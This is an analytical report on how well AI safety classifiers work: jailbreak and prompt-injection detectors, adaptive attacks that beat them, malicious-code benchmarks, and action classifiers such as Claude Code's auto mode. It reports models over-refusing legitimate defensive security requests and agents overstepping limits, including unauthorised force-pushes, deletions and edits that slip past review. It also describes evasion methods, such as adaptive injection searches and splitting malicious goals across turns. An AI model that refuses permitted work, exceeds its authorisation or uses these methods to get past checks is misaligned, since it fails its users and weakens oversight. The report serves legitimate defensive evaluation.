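Jailbreak wording can also hide harmful requests from a filter that looks for harmful content. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied ten jailbreak methods to 1,879 harmful requests. The share caught by Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter fell by 24 to 37 percentage points, although the requests still asked for the same things. So a detector trained on the form of attacks tends to flag harmless requests, while one trained on harmful content tends to miss disguised ones.

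Yang and colleagues tried to fix this by reversing three known disguises before the text reaches Llama Guard and by giving Llama Guard extra training on jailbreaks. The combination caught 94% of the jailbreaks, compared with 58% for the best existing filter they tested. The extra training contributed more than the decoding. But the test used the same three disguises the decoder reverses, and an attacker could choose a different one.

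BELLS-O did not test agents, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, or live traffic. Its jailbreak results also come from a single run.

The survey by Wang and colleagues did include multi-turn attacks. One of them, X-Teaming, uses several cooperating AI agents that change their approach as the conversation develops. It succeeded 91% of the time against Llama-3-8B with no filter. It succeeded at least that often with 11 of the 13 filter set-ups, and the best filter only reduced the rate to 64%. Prompt Guard let all of these attacks through, although it had blocked every multi-turn attack in the *SelfGrader* tests. A detector's result on one multi-turn attack is evidently a poor guide to its result on another.

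### Prompt injection

The ranking changes for prompt injection. Waibl and colleagues tested detectors on two public datasets containing 462 injections and 1,766 harmless texts in total. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the injections and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the injections.

If an agent read 200 harmless texts like these in a session, PIGuard would raise fewer than one false alarm on average, and Lakera Guard would raise about 29. A developer would probably switch Lakera Guard off, or at least change its default settings, even though it catches slightly more injections.

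The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because the researchers asked them whether a text was harmful rather than whether it contained an injection. An injected instruction, such as one to forward a document, may not be harmful in itself. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better question might narrow the gap.

The averages also combine two datasets with very different results. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 93.5% of the injections in one and 22.8% in the other. PIGuard varied less, catching 99.0% and 85.2%. Both datasets have been public since 2024 or earlier, so detectors may have been trained on some of their examples, which would make the scores too high.

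PIGuard's false-positive rate depends heavily on the type of harmless text. It flagged 0.3% of the harmless texts in the injection datasets, but 58.5% of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Neither figure measures how it would perform on the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads at work.

### When the attacker adapts

BELLS-O used only fixed test sets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of the defences were detectors. The others added protective instructions to the prompt, trained the model to resist attacks, or used a hidden check to detect whether an injection had taken over.

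The developers of most of the 12 defences originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team chose the attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence, and the test tasks differed, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

To test the detectors, the team used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, travel bookings and office documents. In each of 80 scenarios, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attacker can plant text in something the agent will read. A language model wrote candidate texts, and a second model scored how close each came to success. The program kept the promising ones and prompted for improved versions, making up to 800 attempts per scenario. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score.

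The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median attempts before first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
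| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best. It stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also had the best balance between catching injections and avoiding false alarms in BELLS-O.

PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, from 74% without a detector to 39%. A drop this large is hard to reconcile with its false-positive rate of 0.3% on the harmless texts in the BELLS-O datasets, unless PIGuard flags the text an agent reads at work more often. One false alarm can also ruin a task that involves several steps. Prompt Guard barely reduced the share of tasks completed, but it stopped very few attacks.

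The results also depended on the agent's model. With GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise these rates. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the attack may succeed less often against agents built on current ones.

The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges in the same simulated workplace, covering several models and defences. Participants typed a text, watched the agent respond and tried again. They did not know whether a defence was in place. For each challenge, at least one participant succeeded.

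The team could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. As a group, people succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the automated attack was about as good as a strong human contestant, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of such a search.

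### Why hostile instructions get through

Many of the successful attack texts read like ordinary workplace notes about a procedure to follow. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not flag them without raising many more false alarms on harmless text. Harmless workplace messages also ask people to do things, so whether a message is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. A detector given only the text lacks this information.

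A better training set can only partly solve this. If the same sentence can be legitimate in one document and hostile in another, a classifier that reads only the sentence has to give it the same score in both, so it can't catch the hostile use without also flagging the legitimate one. A detector could do better if it also received the user's request and the source of the text.

Like neural networks in general, detectors can give a different output after a small change in the input. In 2017, researchers found that an attacker who could fool an image classifier could also fool a second network meant to detect the attack. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues either. An extra filter helps most when it catches attacks the others miss, but filters trained on similar collections of known attacks will probably miss many of the same ones.

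### The case for using them anyway

Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as easy to deploy and as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks. Their figures support this more for some detectors than for others. PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI's detector halved it, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly changed it.

A detector can also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median before the first success rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one. This is a small obstacle for a program that can make hundreds of attempts, but it matters more if each failed attempt carries a risk. OpenAI, for example, can restrict developers' access after repeated suspicious activity, so someone who needs 46 attempts at a jailbreak may lose access before finding one that works.

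That deterrent is weaker against prompt injection because the attacker is not the user and can test injections on a private copy of the same assistant before planting one in a real project. If the detector is free to download, the attacker can test against it without involving the company that runs the assistant.

AI developers also build their own classifiers to make attacks harder. Anthropic has trained a series of filters called Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language. The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different harmful requests. An attacker who has to find a new technique for every request has a much harder job, even if some attempts still succeed. The tests in Anthropic's first paper on the method, from 2025, involved thousands of hours of red teaming,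 in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses.

Waibl and colleagues could not include these classifiers in BELLS-O because Anthropic runs them around its own models and does not offer them separately. Their error rates are therefore hard to compare with those of the detectors above. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its newer Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique in the Amazon report, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will work against a new technique.

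Frequent updates are another way to keep up with attackers. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that regularly collects new jailbreak prompts and research papers from the web. It compares each incoming prompt with the attacks it has on file. A second check examines the main model's reply, and if it catches an attack the first check missed, the system adds that prompt to its files. When the detector started with no attacks on file, its average detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

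With full files, GuardrailAgent caught about 93% of jailbreaks at the first check, while Llama Guard 4 caught 68% of the same prompts and Prompt Guard 54%. But GuardrailAgent learns from its mistakes only when the second check catches them. Some attacks in the test adapted to the chatbot behind the filter rather than to GuardrailAgent itself, and the chatbots were old models chosen for their weak defences. Attacks that adapted to GuardrailAgent would be a harder test, as attacks that adapted to Prompt Guard were in the *SelfGrader* experiments.

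### Source code and repository text

Published tests of these detectors on source code and repository text are scarce. BELLS-O has no dataset of either kind, and Nasr and colleagues used scenarios involving office work and travel. This is a serious gap for coding assistants, because software projects are full of commands. README files contain instructions to install packages and run scripts, and deployment guides may include steps to delete a directory or copy a key to a server. Many projects also contain rule files written for AI agents to change what they do.

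A detector that has learned to treat instructions as a sign of an attack could flag a large share of this material. In the closest evidence, BELLS-O put harmless requests inside structured formats such as JSON and XML, which are also common in configuration files. The median dedicated detector flagged 82% of them, and the median general model flagged about 44%. At least some of these prompts also contained typical jailbreak wording, so the format may not be the main cause. Detectors would probably flag ordinary configuration files less often, but these figures don't show how much less.

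Detectors might also raise false alarms on text that the agent needs. In AgentDojo, Protect AI's detector mistook some secrets, such as passwords or codes, for attacks and removed them from what the agent read, which accidentally stopped some attempts to steal them. Long random-looking strings are common in software projects and often harmless, and an agent may be unable to finish its task if a filter deletes them.

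The source of a text may be a better guide to whether it is an attack than its wording. "Run this script before every commit" is a normal instruction from a project's maintainers but a possible attack in an issue opened by a stranger. GitHub's rule of hiding comments by people without write access is based on the source, so it works without interpreting the text. The rule can't help if an attacker gets text into a file that the project trusts, such as a downloaded library, so a detector could still be useful there.

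Teams considering a detector can measure its false-positive rate on the text their assistant will read. They can run it over their own documentation, past issues and build logs, where nearly every flag will be a false alarm. This test would not show how many attacks the detector misses.

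## Can a filter tell a malicious coding request from a legitimate one?

A malicious coding request may contain no jailbreak wording or planted instructions, and it may be worded exactly like a legitimate one. For example, a network administrator and an intruder might both ask a coding assistant for a port scanner, a program that tries the numbered ports on a computer to see which ones respond. The administrator wants to find services that a colleague left open by mistake, while the intruder wants to find a way in. Similarly, defenders use a proof-of-concept exploit, a short program that demonstrates a flaw, to check that a patch works, while attackers use it on machines without the patch. Security specialists call such tools dual-use.

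Bayes' rule shows how much a filter can learn from the text alone:

odds that the user is malicious after reading the text = odds before reading it × P(text | malicious user) / P(text | legitimate user)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a request, its text doesn't help a filter tell them apart. A request to write ransomware is strong evidence of malice because hardly any legitimate user sends one. Most requests for security work fall between these two cases. Information about who the user is or what the account has done before can also give a filter a better estimate of the likelihood of malice before it considers the text.

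### How benchmarks label requests

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. Researchers usually labeled a prompt malicious based on its origin. They wrote some prompts to be malicious, had a model generate others, and derived others from real malware.

A filter can tell that a request for ransomware is malicious, but it cannot do the same for dual-use requests. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes ASTRA, a collection of 1,995 prompts that present harmful tasks as penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), compliance audits or security research. These prompts count as malicious because their creators meant them to be, but a real penetration tester might send a very similar prompt. As with planted instructions, a filter that reads only the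 text may be unable to tell the two apart. BELLS-O does not test this because it has no borderline requests.

Collections also differ in whether they ask for working code or for an explanation. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished test of 13 coding models, which refused nearly all requests to explain harmful techniques. The models refused matching requests for working code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. A refusal rate that combines both kinds of request therefore depends on the proportion of each, and it can hide a low refusal rate for working code, which is the more important weakness in a coding assistant.

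### From compliance to code that runs

The simplest measure is how often models refuse malicious requests. RMCBench, from 2024, tested 11 models of the time on 473 malicious prompts, and they refused only 28.7%. They refused 40.4% when the prompt described the program in words, but 11.5% when it gave them malicious code to work on.

A model can comply with a malicious request and still produce something useless, so MalwareBench, introduced in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), grades each answer on four levels, from irrelevant to fully working malicious code. The benchmark has 320 malicious tasks, each rewritten with 11 jailbreak methods. According to Young and Moody's review, 29 models refused 60.9% of the plain requests and 39.9% of the rewritten ones. The best automatic judge agreed with human experts on about 80% of 300 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

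RedCode, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents, relies less on reading answers. In 160 of its tests, the agent is asked to write harmful software, and VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, checks the result. In another 4,050, the agent is asked to do something risky inside a sandbox, and scripts check whether it did. More capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective malware, which a refusal rate would not show.

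In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed each request through four stages. One model judged whether the agent had complied and whether the resulting code was harmful. Software then checked the harmful code for syntax errors, and a separate agent tried to run it in a sandbox. Each percentage below is a share of all requests, averaged over seven models in the first row and six in the others.

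| What the attacker supplies | Agent complied | Code was harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written request only | 61% | 58% | 52% | 27% |
| One unfinished malicious file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| An unfinished malicious project | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The agents complied much more often when a request came with surrounding code. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 32% of written requests and 91% of unfinished projects, probably because filling in a missing function looks like ordinary programming. The 4% in the second row doesn't show caution, because in about half of those runs the agent had trouble using its editing tool to replace the missing part. Newer agents may not have that difficulty. Code that ran without errors might still fail in a real attack, because the sandbox restricted network access and contained no real victim.

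GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 15% of written requests that named the attack, but for 49% of those that only described what the program should do. Six of the seven models were more likely to produce harmful code inside an agent than when asked directly. In some logged cases, the model refused, the agent software automatically prompted it to continue, and the model then reframed the task as a demonstration and wrote the code. In an agent, a refusal by the model is therefore a weaker barrier than a block that ends the session.

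Saha and colleagues also told the agent to inspect the request and the project for possible harm before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points for four of five models and hardly changed for the fifth. They tested this only on malicious projects, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate ones the agent would have turned down.

The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

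### When defenders are refused

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these benchmarks. In 2024 Meta's CyberSecEval 2 added the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless security requests resembling malicious ones that a model declines. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, found that Llama 3 models complied with clearly malicious prompts or ran malicious code in 1% to 26% of cases. Those figures don't measure how the models respond to defenders.

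In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured false refusals on 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

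These models date from 2024, and the researchers defined refusal broadly. They searched replies for typical refusal phrases and also counted generic guidance and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so the 12.2% includes some replies that gave partial help.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But predictions of refusal based on a list of such words, even combined with signs of authorisation, scored only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to how closely a request related to attacks, and most defensive work is also closely related to attacks.

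The model seemed to refuse more often when users said they were authorised. It refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. That is better evidence than the first comparison, though a retry alone may have turned some refusals into answers. The model also refused 50% of prompts that had both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

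Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which would be reasonable, since an attacker can type "I am authorised" as easily as a defender can. Models can also make the opposite error and accept false claims. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

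### What the cyber classifiers block

If intent is unreadable, a filter can weigh consequences instead. Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *B* the benefit of helping a legitimate user and *H* the harm of helping an attacker. Helping is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

If *H* is 1,000 times *B*, the filter should block when *p* exceeds about 0.1%, even though nearly all the users it blocks at that threshold are legitimate.

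In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for rules that judge a request by its technical content, not by the user's stated purpose. They rate that content on how much it contributes to an attack, how risky and complex it is, how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users need it.

Anthropic follows similar reasoning in the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which also apply when developers use the model in Claude Code:

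| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

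Under this scheme, a port scanner is probably low-risk and a new exploit is high-risk, no matter who asks. Anthropic blocks some low-risk requests as a "safety margin", accepting false alarms so that fewer high-risk requests get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Fable 5.1 checks requests in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated red teams, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

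Unlike Fable 5, the newer model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source. A filter can therefore treat the form of the code as a clue to intent, though this works poorly for open-source software, where attackers have the source too. Malware analysis, a benign use, can also be hard for the classifier to distinguish from a search for vulnerabilities, since it often involves studying a compiled program.

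Published error rates are harder to interpret than the rules. In Anthropic's own test of the harmful categories, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all or nearly all of the harmful requests. They also intervened so consistently in tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over blocked requests. Both results are good evidence that the classifiers stop undisguised misuse. But classifiers with a wide safety margin should do well on plainly harmful requests, and the drawback of that margin shows up only in false alarms. Anthropic's summary gives a ranking for false alarms, in which Fable 5.1 has fewer than Fable 5 had at launch and more than Opus 5.

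A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5% for Fable 5, but had seen a much larger share of legitimate security prompts trigger the safeguards. Both could be true. The 5% may cover all kinds of work, in which case it would be much lower than the rate for security work alone. Or it may be the share of sessions with any block, which would include justified blocks and so would not be a false-positive rate.

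The latest figure, from November, is that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the safeguards still catch the same share of malicious requests, nearly all of the reduction was in false alarms, but the figure does not show how many remain.

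In early 2026 OpenAI expected that rerouting suspicious Codex requests would affect "a very small portion of traffic". That estimate doesn't show what share of legitimate requests would be rerouted or how many attacks would be missed.

### Verified access

Checking who the user is changes the decision by lowering *p*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with the same weights. The difference is that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

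| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show government identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A company's own red team must document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. For the highest level, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

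The filters still apply to approved users. Every approval level prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, so a request's text still matters when it is incriminating. Anthropic also warns that approved users may be blocked from doing work that their level allows.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access for Cyber. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced classifier refusals for approved defenders doing work such as malware analysis and patch validation, but still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. It had also trained a separate model for this group, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower threshold for helping with security work, and reports that the programme is growing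 to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Verification leaves a gap in the most dangerous dual-use cases, because the provider can establish that someone is a penetration tester but usually can't see who owns the system being tested. OpenAI forbids members to test systems without the owner's explicit authorisation, but a prompt rarely contains proof of it. Attackers also have a reason to steal verified accounts, so it makes sense that both companies require security measures such as phishing-resistant login methods.

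### Judging the pattern of use

An attacker can split a malicious program into pieces that each look harmless. MOCHA, a 2025 benchmark in Young and Moody's review, tests this with 3,601 conversations, each spreading one malicious goal over several requests. For the worst-affected of 20 models, the refusal rate was 54.1 percentage points lower than without splitting. A filter has a chance of recognising the goal only if it checks the whole conversation rather than scoring each message separately. If the attacker spreads the pieces over several sessions, only a check on the account's history can connect them.

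In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped hackers who used Claude to write or fix pieces of malicious code and tried to get around its safeguards by prompting repeatedly, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025). A single request to fix a function may be impossible to classify, but fifty related requests from one account, some of them reworded after a block, are much stronger evidence of misuse.

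But by the time an account's history shows a clear pattern, the attacker may have most of the program, and someone who divides the work among several accounts leaves a fainter pattern in each. The provider also has to keep conversations that many companies would prefer it to delete. Anthropic requires data retention for members of its programme, but exempts some organisations' internal work. Blocking individual requests therefore remains useful where a single answer could do serious damage. Account history is better suited to ambiguous work, where blocking every request would mostly hurt defenders.

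Campbell and colleagues object that filters burden defenders more than attackers, who can switch to models without safeguards. This objection is convincing for a port scanner, because free ones are easy to find. It is less convincing for the best models, because an attacker who has to use a weaker one loses capability. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 5 built them in 131.

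That advantage shrinks as other models catch up, so the boundary should move too. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by comparing what a jailbreak makes possible with what existing tools can already do. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

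## How accurate are the classifiers that approve or block a coding agent's actions?

An agent can do damage even when its user is honest and nobody has attacked it, so an action classifier has to judge both whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The best documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions start in this mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

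### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, as do actions the user has already allowed through a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

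Users' rules could undermine this arrangement. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules.

The classifier applies a written policy with more than twenty default rules that block actions such as overwriting a project's history, switching off logging and searching for usable credentials. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing libraries that the project already lists. The classifier then considers what the user authorised, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

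The classifier's fast and slow stages receive the same policy and session record. The fast stage outputs yes or no as a single token, while the slow stage reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slow stage, which takes more compute, rarely runs.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, because files, web pages and command output can contain planted instructions. The agent still reads those results, so an injection can still succeed if it gets past Claude Code's injection detector and steers the agent into an action that the classifier approves without seeing the injected text.

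Anthropic also varied how much information the classifier received. Including the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A known weakness of the chosen design is that if the agent uses an identifier the user never mentioned, such as "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up.

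### Anthropic's own tests

The error rates given earlier for this classifier date from March 2026, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 10,000 harmless actions were tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the 52 dangerous ones were cases of overreach that an employee had refused or flagged afterwards. Anthropic also ran a third test with 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many obfuscated.

| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
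|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The full system misses some dangerous actions because the slow stage releases what the fast stage stopped. These actions make up roughly three-fifths of the missed overreach and two-thirds of the missed leaks.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

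This may be why the classifier did better on leaks. A user's request rarely involves sending secrets to an unknown server, whereas overreach looks like ordinary work taken too far. By August, Anthropic had put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to exfiltration, but applying the same rule to every deletion would make the agent useless.

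### People as the alternative

Anthropic describes auto mode as substantially better than running with no checks, but arguably worse than reading every request carefully. An approval rate of 97% doesn't show how many people read requests carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. This command would not have run even if the tester had approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

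The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Having a person review the commands that the classifier approved would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it caught, presumably because the danger in the missed ones was harder to see.

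The testers had no project of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more alert than usual. These artificial conditions cast less doubt on the decline over a session than on the 13.6% figure, because they stayed the same throughout.

The 89% should also be read with caution. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, or how many different dangerous commands there were. If there were only a few dozen, the result rests on much less evidence than 1,053 cases suggest. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the doubtful cases in which the classifier tends to misread consent.

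### Results from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, all from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

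All these sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them all for review. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary sessions, and the comparison between modes could be misleading. If auto mode sessions were more often flagged for attempts that caused no harm, the share with real harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented none. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result is consistent with the tester study but is much weaker evidence than that study that auto mode itself reduces harm.

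Apollo Research's test, which used attacks that Anthropic never saw, was a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of all attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so it somewhat overstates how well the new version handles new attacks. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the attacks in that set, the new one would have missed about 8%, and most of the gain would have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the new version, so some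 of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall.

Customers' accounts are weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the payroll company Gusto reports at least one block in roughly 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a wrong block, so false alarms alone could produce that figure. One Gusto engineer still checks every action by hand when working on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

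### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found far worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. For example, a user might ask it to delete old files without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. For instance, when the expected command-line tool was missing, agents got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. The published rates imply that about 36% of the out-of-bounds actions were unreviewed edits, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them.

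Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-bounds ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance.

The false positive rates of 0.4% and 31.9% differ largely because the workloads differ. Most of an agent's actions in normal use are routine, whereas even the permitted actions in these tests were deletions, restarts and cancellations, which a cautious classifier could reasonably block.

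The gap in misses has more to do with how each test defined "authorised". In Anthropic's test, an action counted as overreach if an employee had objected to it or someone had flagged it later. Ji and colleagues compared each action with a list of permitted targets, and the user's request did not necessarily include enough information to work out what was on that list.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Again, none was significantly more likely to block an out-of-bounds action than a permitted one. But 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither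 in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and project. They asked each classifier to judge the same actions again, with and without the rule:

| Product | Misses without the rule | Misses with it | Wrong blocks without the rule | Wrong blocks with it |
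|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and wrong blocks both fell sharply, which no change of threshold could achieve, so most of the original errors came from missing information. Using a stronger model did not make up for that missing information. For Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 with a more capable reviewer. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the slow stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

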